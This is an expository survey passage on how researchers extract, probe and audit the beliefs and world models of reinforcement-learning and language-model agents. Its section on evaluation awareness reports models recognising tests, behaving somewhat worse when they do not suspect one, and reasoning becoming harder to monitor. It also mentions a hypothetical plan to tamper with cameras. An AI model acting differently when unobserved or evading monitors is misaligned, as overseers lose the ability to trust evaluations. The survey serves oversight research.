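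The models were accurate only where the task required it. In a grid where the agent collected apples and avoided fires, a typical model predicted the effects of moving down or right but not of moving up or left. Another design produced outputs that nobody could interpret, yet its policies earned almost as much reward, so people can't always read predictions even when they take the form of observations. In a racing game, the agent could drive with 70% of the frames missing, and its model predicted upcoming bends, though it sometimes predicted bends that weren't there.

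Armstrong proposed a related research programme in *Force neural nets to use models, then detect these*. He thought people's values lie partly in their mental models, and suggested practising on artificial agents before trying to find such models in people. Researchers might train a network to answer questions about a game while playing it, and pressure it to stay simple so that it reused the same concepts for both tasks. Or they might train it to advise another player who could respond only to a fixed list of features. They would then search the network for the model, study how it was stored, and change the network's design to see whether the findings held.

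The proposal includes no experiments, and its readers raised two useful objections. One reader pointed out that counting the spaceships on a screen requires recognition but not prediction, and suggested looking for parts of the network that predict the future activity of other parts. Another expected that a policy for balancing a pole would not encode the pole's mass, because the same policy works for a range of masses. Similarly, Freeman and colleagues show that a controller designed for randomly chosen dynamics can often balance the real pole.

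### Later designs

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits an agent's Q-values by time rather than by future state, which the paper notes no one had shown to work in complex environments. The agent predicts the reward at each of the next $N$ steps, plus a total for everything after that, and these predictions add up to its Q-value. In the paper's example, a drone's Q-values for two paths are 3.26 and 3.52. The individual predictions show that the first path leads to a single large reward at the end, while the second gives a steady series of small ones.

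They retrained existing agents for three Atari games to make such predictions, which had little effect on performance but made training about 10% slower. In Space Invaders, one agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, with less certainty about the later ones. These reports show when an agent expects a reward but not what will produce it. For example, the robot would report that it expected a reward after its next push, but not which room it expected to reach.

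In 2025, Kuo and colleagues also built prediction into their agents' training. Zhu describes newer "world-action models", which combine predicting the world with generating actions. Investigators would still have to test whether the actions depend on the predictions. The agent in *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) estimates what an observer thinks it is trying to do, so that it can act in a way the observer will understand, or explain itself when it can't.

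### The cost of readable expectations

Belief maps can be very large. The taxi problem has 500 states and 6 actions, so it needs 3,000 Q-values but 9 million map entries. For deep Q-learning in cart-pole, the map's network had about 60 times as many weights as the one that chose actions, judging by the layer sizes listed by Yau and colleagues. They suggest predicting a smaller set of human concepts instead. A chess agent might then explain a move by reporting that it expects to pin a knight, without listing every possible board.

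A smaller vocabulary also limits what the agent can report. If the robot can name only rooms, it can't warn its owners that it expects to find people in the store. Even detailed predictions can omit what matters. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that plans by predicting what cameras will show. A plan to tamper with the cameras could look good in its predictions even though the real outcome would be terrible.

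Reports may also become unreliable when conditions change. If someone altered the hall so that a push reached the store only 30% of the time, the robot's old map would still give 70%. The forecast would be wrong, but the map would still correctly describe what the robot had learned to expect. A neural network's map could be wrong about the agent too, because the map and the Q-values might respond differently to an unfamiliar state. An investigator who knows the rewards can check for this by calculating Q-values from the map and comparing them with the agent's. A mismatch would show that the map no longer explains the agent's values, but a match would be weaker evidence, since many different maps can give the same values.

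Roy and colleagues leave open how accurate their agents' reports would be in conditions not covered by the training on correct answers. The same concern applies to language models' verbal reports. Roy and colleagues' method lets researchers change a report in the new conditions and see whether the agent responds. This tests whether the report guides the agent's behaviour, but not whether the report is accurate, because an agent can act on a false report.

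## Stated, decoded and acted-on beliefs in language-model agents

Roy and colleagues had to add an output to their agents to read the agents' beliefs about where the ducks were. A language model already produces text, so an investigator can ask it what it believes. Suppose a language model now controls the robot. It receives a description of the hall, writes out some reasoning and names an action. When an investigator asks how likely a push is to reach the store, it answers 0.7.

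This robot would have done much of its learning before reinforcement learning began. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large amount of text, then reward it for completing tasks. Zhu points out that the text describes many actions and their consequences, so predicting words can teach a model to choose actions, predict their effects, or infer which action led from one situation to another. The robot's 0.7 might therefore come from what people have written about doors and halls rather than from anything that happened in this hall.

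The hall has three states, but a language-model agent, such as one that browses the web, could be in more situations than anyone could list. An investigator therefore can't compute a correct belief state for it, or repeat a query for every state, action and next state. Most experiments avoid this problem by using small games or by asking about one yes-or-no fact at a time.

For a single fact, an investigator can compare the probability that the agent states, the one that a probe decodes from its activations, and the one that its choices imply. The three can differ. Stating a number is itself an action, which training may have shaped separately from the agent's other actions. A probe trained on the truth may be more accurate than the agent's own belief. The agent's choices also depend on what it values and how consistently it acts.

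### Probabilities, decisions and bets

In 2025, Pal and colleagues tested whether language models bet in the direction their stated probabilities implied. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, wanted a stricter test that didn't require knowing what a model values. They gave GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout 200 cases from each of four medical settings. In separate conversations, they asked each model for the probability that the patient had a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

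In their main test, Yamin and colleagues checked whether the decision contained information that the stated probability lacked. Suppose the robot always answers 0.7 but pushes more often when a push would in fact reach the store. It must be using information that its answer omits. The researchers therefore predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. If the probability summarised everything the model used, adding the decision would not improve the prediction.

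A statistical test found some leftover information in all 16 combinations of model and medical setting. Adding the decision cut the prediction error by an average of 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 4.9% to 6.2% for the other three models, though for two of those three the margin of error included zero. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shifted consistently as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly did not in one. The researchers caution that a model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

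A model can also fail the main test without hiding anything. If it has a definite belief about each patient but the number it states is a little off each time, its decision is a second reading of the same belief and naturally adds information. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this by treating every answer as an imperfect reading of one hidden number $z$, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assume

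$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, but each question can have its own threshold.

Nine models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social-science experiment would score higher. Three questions asked for a probability in some form and 13 asked for decisions, including bets at various odds. A bet that wins $r$ points if the event happens and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability exceeds $1/(r+1)$. A model that accepts at $r = 4$ but refuses at $r = 2$ therefore acts as if the probability lies between 20% and 33%, much as the robot's switching point revealed its belief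 about a push.

For highly capable models, Smolin and Wilder could infer $z$ from either the probability questions or the model's decisions, and use it to rank cases by the other. These rankings scored between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent. They acted on different thresholds when equivalent questions set the same threshold as a bet, a pair of costs or a plain percentage, and they often needed to be surer before they would bet.

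The result supports the as-if claim that one number predicts many choices. It doesn't show that the model stores that number, because a model that worked out a good estimate anew for each question would be just as consistent. An investigator may also measure different beliefs in different conversations with the same network. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability many times after each piece. Which piece preceded an answer accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

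### Decoded beliefs and the choices they would support

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares all three kinds of evidence in games with hidden information. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played poker, a hidden-identity word game, and repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. In four of five comparisons, linear probes recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the models' own answers did. The researchers had to use a cruder readout for the fifth, which tested the secret word in the word game.

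In the repeated games, they then calculated the best action for a player who held the decoded belief about the opponent. That action would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Llama's own play closed 34.4% of the gap between random and perfect play, and acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. Acting on the models' stated beliefs would also have earned more than their actual play.

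However, the activations may add little here. The opponent's strategy is just how often it plays each action, and a probe trained on the game history in the prompt did nearly as well as one trained on the activations. Also, not every bad choice involves a belief. In Sobotka and colleagues' sample prompt, action A gives 4.2 or 4.4 points and action B gives 9.6 or 7.9, yet the history has the player choosing A in two of the three rounds shown, which no belief about the opponent could justify. If payoffs are drawn independently at random, half of all such games have one action that is better whatever the opponent does.

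Edits to the activations gave weaker results than in Sokoban. In around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%, pushing the models' activations towards a different opponent strategy moved their choices closer to the ones they made against such an opponent. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed their choices much more, but did not reliably increase their earnings.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a small grid where the model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to decode its beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and inverse reinforcement learning to infer the value it assigned to each state. They defined the belief-action gap as the value the model lost by not taking the best action according to those beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when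 they forced an immediate answer and 0.268 after the model had reasoned. The probes were less accurate after reasoning, so more accurate beliefs about the grid don't seem to explain the smaller gap.

These gaps depend on the inferred values, which predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, with four actions to choose from. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the drop may come from the fitting. Their simplest evidence, which doesn't depend on the values, is three examples in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

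### The belief that this is a test

Suppose the robot's owners sometimes inspect it, and it waits in the hall whenever it believes they are doing so. Its behaviour during inspections would not show what it does on other days, even if it knew the odds of a push exactly. Safety researchers have the same worry about language models, and call a model's belief that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The belief is usually true when a model is being tested, so the concern is whether it changes the model's behaviour.

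The easiest way to measure how often a model believes it is being tested is to count how often its written reasoning mentions being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental reinforcement-learning run. The rate depends on how often the model has the belief and how often it writes the belief down. A model that recognised tests 40% of the time throughout would show the same rise if it first mentioned one in 20 of the tests it recognised and later mentioned about half of them.

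To look for the belief itself, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair set the same task, but one tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations,

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(h_i^{\text{user}} - h_i^{\text{evaluator}}\big),$$

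gives a direction, and a new prompt looks more like a test the lower its activations score along it. Heidari and colleagues tried this on six open models, using real user conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer of each model, the probe gave a random benchmark question a more test-like score than a random conversation over 70% of the time. The two sources also differ in topic, style and length, though matching the wording within each pair makes it less likely that the probe responds only to those.

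The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model graded their answers for signs of this awareness, from 0 (none) to 3, and gave at least 93.9% of each model's answers a 0. The probe's scores had almost no correlation with these grades (at most 0.19), and in four of the six models a random direction correlated with the grades as well as the probe did. But every prompt in this comparison was a test from the honesty benchmark, and nearly all the grades were 0, so even a good probe would have had little variation to predict.

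Heidari and colleagues also followed two sizes of the Olmo 3 model through training. The table gives the share of answers with any sign of awareness.

| Stage of training | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After training on preferences | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After training to reason | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The probe could already separate tests from conversations in the models trained only on text. It improved after the models were fine-tuned on examples, and its direction barely changed after that. Later training did not create the distinction, at least in these models, although the larger model mentioned the distinction more often after being trained to reason.

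Steering the activations towards the test side of the direction made some models mention testing more. The average grade rose by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. The direction can therefore affect what a model writes about being tested, but the experiment didn't measure whether it affects its other behaviour.

To find out whether a model acts on a belief that it is being tested, an investigator has to change the cues and compare its actions. They might give it the same task with and without signs of an evaluator, such as an obviously invented company name. A difference shows that the cue affects the model's actions, though it may do so through some other belief. If there is no difference, the model may have missed the cue, or it may have recognised the test and behaved as it always does.

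Developers can also suppress a model's internal representation of being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks), quotes Anthropic's results. Suppressing the representation modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave somewhat worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would recognise misuse the same way with real users.

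More recent system cards suggest that models now say more often that they believe they are being evaluated. Anthropic reports significantly more written evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. It also found hints of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 and a tendency to reason about how outputs would be graded, though the effects on behaviour appeared modest. For Claude Mythos Preview, an online summary titled *Evaluation Awareness* gives a rate of evaluation awareness of about 29%, measured from inside the network.

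OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures a broader category, "verbalized metagaming", which includes reasoning about how an answer will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI advises reading its alignment results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. That is about twice the 20.6% from 2025, but the models differ and the tests probably do too, so the figures don't establish a trend.

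### Why written reasoning can omit a belief

Any of the computation a language model does before writing each word can influence its action without appearing in the text. When reinforcement learning rewards only the final result, as it often does, the model doesn't have to state every belief that affected its choice. Similarly, Roy and colleagues' agents didn't have to use their reports until forgetting made the reports necessary.

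Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and forced it to act, to try to find out when its choice forms. For the median decision, the forced action matched the model's eventual action from about halfway through the reasoning. Where the researchers could identify a sentence in which the model announced its decision, the forced choice had almost always settled earlier, with a median lead of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). However, they could identify the settling point only in hindsight, and the model had switched its preference six times on average before then.

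The written reasoning still influences the action. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, it assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the prompt. A monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore see one influence on the action, but beliefs that never appear in the reasoning may also affect it.

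Training may also change how much the text reveals. In an article on metagaming, OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not remain legible during training, and recommends studying it throughout. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6. If a later model mentions tests less often, that alone will not show that it recognises fewer of them.

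### Predicting what an action will do

A belief about being tested is about the agent's present situation rather than the results of its actions. For a language agent, those results are usually more text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the history and the agent's latest action. In one example, an agent runs a script, and the model must infer from the array sizes that the program will run out of memory, then produce the error message.

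Reinforcement learning can greatly improve such predictions if it rewards them. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains an agent to predict the next state before any training on the tasks, and rewards predictions that resemble the actual next state. Accuracy on 512 unseen examples per benchmark rose from 16.8% to 76.2% in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and from 18.9% to 73.8% in τ² Bench, where the agent deals with simulated customers. Some of this gain may come from learning what the environment's replies usually look like. The result also does not show whether an agent rewarded only for finishing tasks would acquire an implicit world model.

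The agent might not use its predictions even if they are accurate. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares several designs that build predictions into the decision. In one, a world model predicts the result of each candidate action, a second model scores the results, and the agent takes the best-scoring action. In another, the agent drafts an action, reads a prediction of its result and revises the draft. An investigator could alter the prediction in either design and see whether the action changes, much as Roy and colleagues did with the ducks.

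The goal queries of Richens and colleagues should also work on language models, which accept any goal that someone can put into words, including "at most 6 successes in ten tries". The answers might be hard to interpret, since weaker models already act on different thresholds when a question is reworded. Smolin and Wilder's bets are similar to such queries, but they concern facts about a patient or a player, not the results of the model's own actions. Okcu and colleagues, working in the opposite direction from Letcher and colleagues, infer values by assuming that the model knows where each move leads, so a false belief about a move would appear in their results as a strange preference.

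## Using extracted beliefs to predict and prevent failures

An agent with a false belief about its environment may do well until it meets a situation where the belief matters. An investigator who recovers the belief can look for such situations in advance. Suppose the robot learned in a hall where a push reached the store 70% of the time, but the store door now jams and a push succeeds only 20% of the time. Reaching the store is worth 1, a failed push is worth nothing and waiting is worth 0.5. If the robot still believes that a push succeeds 70% of the time, it will push, averaging 0.3 less per push than it would by waiting.

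### Auditing the robot

The investigator first extracts the robot's belief, for example by offering it bets on ten pushes, as in the algorithm of Richens and colleagues. If the robot switches bets at 7, the estimate is 0.7. If the robot's failure rate by its own model is at most 0.1, their error bound puts the belief at about 0.53 or higher, which is enough to make it push. The investigator then needs a reliable estimate of how often the real door opens. Ten trial pushes may be enough to reveal the problem, since a door that opened 70% of the time would open on two or fewer of them only about 0.16% of the time. Comparing the robot's belief with the real door's rate exposes the error before the robot goes to work. A simulator could replace the trial pushes, but only if someone has updated it since the door began to jam.

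Putting the robot in front of the jammed door and watching it push would be simpler, but it would test only one goal. The investigator can also use the extracted belief to predict that the robot will push whenever waiting is worth less than 0.7, including for goals nobody has tried.

A real audit would find many disagreements, and most might not matter. To rank them, the investigator can calculate what each one costs:

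$$\text{loss} = \max_a Q_{\text{real}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{real}}(s,\hat a),$$

where $\hat a$ is the action that looks best under the agent's model and $Q_{\text{real}}$ is the value of an action under the measured dynamics. Suppose the robot works near four doors, each leading to something worth 1, and waiting is still worth 0.5.

| Door | Believed chance | Measured chance | Robot's choice | Loss per decision |
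|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0.70 | 0.20 | push | 0.30 |
| Workshop | 0.95 | 0.55 | push | 0 |
| Office | 0.45 | 0.75 | wait | 0.25 |
| Lift | 0.55 | 0.45 | push | 0.05 |

The robot is badly wrong about the workshop, but the error does no harm because pushing is the better choice anyway. If waiting were worth 0.9, the robot would lose 0.35 by making the same error. An investigator who doesn't know the robot's future goals should therefore rank the doors by the size of the error, because that is the most the robot could lose from it.

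The owners can then retrain the robot with jammed doors, restrict it by blocking pushes at the store, or correct its model. If the robot plans with an explicit model, they can easily correct it by replacing 0.7 with 0.2. A model-free robot has no such number to replace, and correcting the investigator's extracted copy doesn't change the robot, though the owners could train a new policy inside the corrected copy. After any retraining, the investigator should extract the belief again, because the robot may have learned to avoid this door without learning how often it opens.

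An audit can also raise false alarms, because errors in the extraction look like false beliefs. Letcher and colleagues extracted models from two agents in MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill. One agent trained on goals for position and the other on goals for velocity. Measured by squared error, the extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The agents may have learned the same mistakes, but the extraction method may also have introduced them. An investigator could check by running the method on an agent known to use the true dynamics and seeing which errors still appear.

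### When the goal is wrong instead

So far the investigator has known what the robot wants, but an investigator who doesn't may mistake a wrong goal for a wrong belief. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents trained on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still skilfully reached the end and usually ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

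An agent that wanted the coin but expected to find it at the end might take the same route. The two explanations predict different results in other tests.

| Test | Agent expects the coin at the end | Agent pursues the end |
|---|---|---|
| Show it the coin and the empty end together | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end |
| Change its decoded expectation of where the coin is | Changes its route | Keeps its route |
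| Let it walk through the end wall | Has reason to stop and look for the coin | May keep going |

Langosco and colleagues ran the wall test, and the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. They also recorded the estimates of the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level and peaked just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference. The policy and the critic had therefore apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

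A wrong goal explains these results better than a wrong expectation does, but the agent might instead be pursuing coins and failing to recognise one in an unfamiliar place. A probe for the coin's position, trained and tested on levels where that position varies, would help check this.

Counting how often the agent gets the coin is a poor test, because many coins lie on the way to the end of the level. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

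Some remedies work for either fault. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The same training would correct a false expectation about where coins are, so we can't tell from its success which fault the agent had. A little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until they had trained with it spread over quite a large area.

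Other remedies depend on the fault. An agent that merely expects the coin in the wrong place needs accurate information, such as a map or some unrewarded experience of the new levels. An agent that wants to reach the end could use the same map to get there faster, so it needs rewards that distinguish the coin from the end, or a training method designed to resolve the ambiguity. *CoinRun* describes such a method, in which an agent kept learning on the new levels without reward information. That agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

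Some failures may involve both a wrong goal and a wrong belief. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They concluded that it had learned to pursue keys, though an agent that pursued chests and expected to find many more of them might do the same. Occasionally the agent also spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display, which suggests that it was pursuing keys and was also wrong about which ones it could reach.

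Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization cannot make this distinction. It asks whether a trajectory $\tau$ is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward $R$ than for a policy without a goal, where the first probability is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

and $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each reward. In a grid test, this correctly separated an agent heading for the goal's old location from one that had lost its way. But the sum runs over rewards and not over beliefs about the environment. If applied to the robot at the jammed door, it would have to explain the push by a wrong goal or by no goal at all. Adding a sum over possible beliefs would fix this, at the price of bringing back the ambiguity between what an agent wants and what it expects.

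### Finding and causing failures in CoinRun

Another group of researchers looked inside a CoinRun agent to see what its value estimates depended on. The coin was the only reward, so the estimate was close to the agent's probability of finishing the level. They used attribution, which divides an output among the activations that produced it. If $F$ calculates the value from a layer's activations $A$, the share of each activation $A_i$ is

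$$A_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial A_i}(\alpha A)\, d\alpha.$$

In effect, this turns all the activations up from zero to their actual levels and records how much each one changes the estimate along the way. These changes add up to $F(A) - F(0)$. The researchers then grouped the activations into a few features, which turned out to respond to things like coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. This let them colour each video frame to show which objects had raised or lowered the estimate.

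This helped the researchers explain some of the agent's failures, which occurred in about one level in 200. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it drifted too far right and couldn't avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared. The researchers also found momentary mistakes by searching for steps where the outcome differed sharply from the agent's estimate. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98%. Another time, the agent's own crouching figure looked like a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

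To test their account, the researchers edited the network to ignore one feature at a time. They predicted that the agent would start colliding with the corresponding object and otherwise play as before. They tested each edited network on 10,000 levels.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
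| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Other or several | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

The extra collisions with enemies moving right are less surprising than they look because enemies can change direction. The edit did not make the agent completely blind to buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible instead, the original agent hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect them.

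This is good evidence that the researchers had identified what the agent responded to, and it shows that such knowledge can be used to predict failures. But they had caused the failures they predicted, and they left open whether similar edits could improve an agent. They also recovered less than a world model. The features show which objects the agent notices and how these affect its estimates, but they don't predict where a jump will land.

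Attribution cannot always identify the goal either. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network could add 1% to its estimate for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both methods give the same total in training but different totals once someone moves the coin.

The method worked well only on agents that had trained on many different levels. Two of the researchers judged whether each feature responded consistently to the same objects and affected the value in a sensible way. Each figure below is the average for two agents trained on the same number of levels.

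| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each one took, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. The researchers suggest that features become interpretable when training is varied enough to force an agent to learn general ones. They consider this highly unproven, partly because the judgements of interpretability were subjective and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. If they are right, the agents most likely to fail in new conditions will also be the hardest for auditors to interpret.

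### What an agent must know to cope with change

An audit checks beliefs one by one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a more general link between what an agent knows and how well it copes with change. They model the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. A distribution shift is either an intervention on these variables, such as fixing one at a certain value, or a random choice among several interventions. The agent is told which shift has occurred and must keep its regret below $\delta$.

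If it can do this for every such shift, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The model's error is zero for an optimal agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. A blog post titled *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to keep control of an outcome despite disturbances, an agent has to know how the outcome's direct causes affect it, how their causes affect them, and so on back through the network.

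The proof uses switching points, much like the bets on the robot's pushes. Suppose the robot must decide whether to take a crowbar to the store. It scores 1 if it takes the crowbar and the door is jammed, or if it leaves the crowbar behind and the door is free, and 0 otherwise. Damp air jams the door 80% of the time. An investigator tells the robot that someone will make the air damp with probability $q$, and will otherwise free the door. The chance of a jam is then $0.8q$, which passes 0.5 when $q$ passes 0.625, so an optimal robot starts taking the crowbar at that point. The investigator sees the switch and calculates the chance that damp air jams the door as $0.5/0.625 = 0.8$.

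A robot with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between about 0.56 and 0.69, implying a probability between 0.73 and 0.89. With a regret of up to 0.01, the implied probability narrows to between 0.79 and 0.81. The investigator can then repeat the test with dry air to learn whether the robot acts as if dampness causes jams or merely accompanies them. If jams are rare in dry air, the alternative has to be jamming the door on purpose, since otherwise the robot would never switch.

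Although the theorem assumes, perhaps unrealistically, that the agent is told what has changed, Richens and Everitt argue that it also applies to agents that can cope without being told. Such an agent could also cope when told, by ignoring the information, so it must have whatever knowledge the easier task requires. A more serious restriction is that the agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including any it cannot observe. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have a less complete model. The theorem also excludes some finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

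The theorem's contrapositive is the most useful form for an auditor. If the model recovered from an agent's policies is further from the truth than a regret of $\delta$ allows, the agent's regret must exceed $\delta$ under some shift. That shift may never happen, so the auditor still has to rank errors by their likely harm. An accurate model doesn't guarantee safety. Richens and Everitt prove that good policies can be calculated from one, but an agent may fail to do the calculation, as when the language model reported a wall in its way and then walked into it.

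Their proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. Taking a crowbar doesn't change whether the door is jammed, but most actions in reinforcement learning change what happens next. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, and shows how to apply it to tasks with hidden states. It also gives an algorithm that recovers causal knowledge from optimal policies and can use what the investigator already knows. Under some conditions, the policies of one robust agent are enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

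### When nobody announces the change

A robot with a memory might learn from failed pushes that a door is jammed. Suppose it initially believes there is a 90% chance that the door is normal, in which case a push succeeds with probability 0.7, and a 10% chance that it is jammed, in which case a push succeeds with probability 0.2. It therefore expects its first push to succeed with probability 0.65. This estimate falls to 0.59 after one failed push and 0.48 after a second, so the robot decides to wait. An investigator who extracted the estimate only at the start would wrongly predict that the robot would keep pushing.

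Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to work out which version of an environment they are in. They prove that if two versions require different actions in the same state, an agent that is near-optimal in both must reach that state with a different memory in each version. They also give conditions under which a decoder could recover the transition probabilities from memory. One condition is that the memory contains enough information to estimate the values of goals that test the immediate effect of each action.

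One experiment used a corridor that leads to a fork, with a goal up one arm or down the other. In half the episodes, the controls for up and down were swapped without notice. An agent without memory reached the right goal 19% of the time, while agents with some form of memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When the agents first reached the fork, a linear probe on their activations could not detect whether the controls were swapped. After an agent with memory had entered an arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time.

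A second decoder used the agent's activations to predict the result of each action at the fork. For one recurrent agent, the decoder's error rate was 17%, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result. For the agent without memory, the decoder did no better than guessing.

The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't strictly test it. The theorem compares the agent with one that chooses correctly straight away, and an agent reaching the fork for the first time can't meet that standard because it has no evidence about the controls. The evidence of separate memories comes from later visits. In an audit, the investigator likewise has to let the agent experience the new conditions before reading its memory, and should record how many failures it takes for the belief to change.

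Designers can avoid needing a decoder by building an agent that represents its beliefs explicitly. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that tracks the probability of each combination of state and environment, so an auditor could read its belief about the door directly.

### From finding errors to fixing them

A recovered model can be useful without making an agent more robust. Letcher and colleagues extracted a model from an agent that controlled Reacher, a simulated arm, and trained new policies inside it. These policies did almost as well as possible on goals the agent had never had, but the arm's physics had not changed, so the experiment did not test robustness to such a change. Similarly, a robot could use its belief of 0.7 for many new goals in the original hall, but once the store door jammed, it would fail at every goal that depended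 on that door.

Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander assistant came closer to repairing a failure, but it corrected the mistakes of human players, not a trained agent. Edits to the Sokoban and chess networks helped them solve problems they had failed before, but neither edit corrected a false belief about the game.

Richens and colleagues suggest using recovered models to debug agents in future work, and Letcher and colleagues hope their results will lead to auditing tools, but neither group tested its methods as a way to find and fix an agent's mistakes. To test this directly, researchers could train several robots, change the door, and use the robots' extracted beliefs to predict which ones would fail and at which goals. They could then retrain some robots on the errors found in this audit and others on the same amount of randomly chosen experience. If the first group failed less often in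 the changed hall, the improvement would be due to the audit and not just to the extra training.
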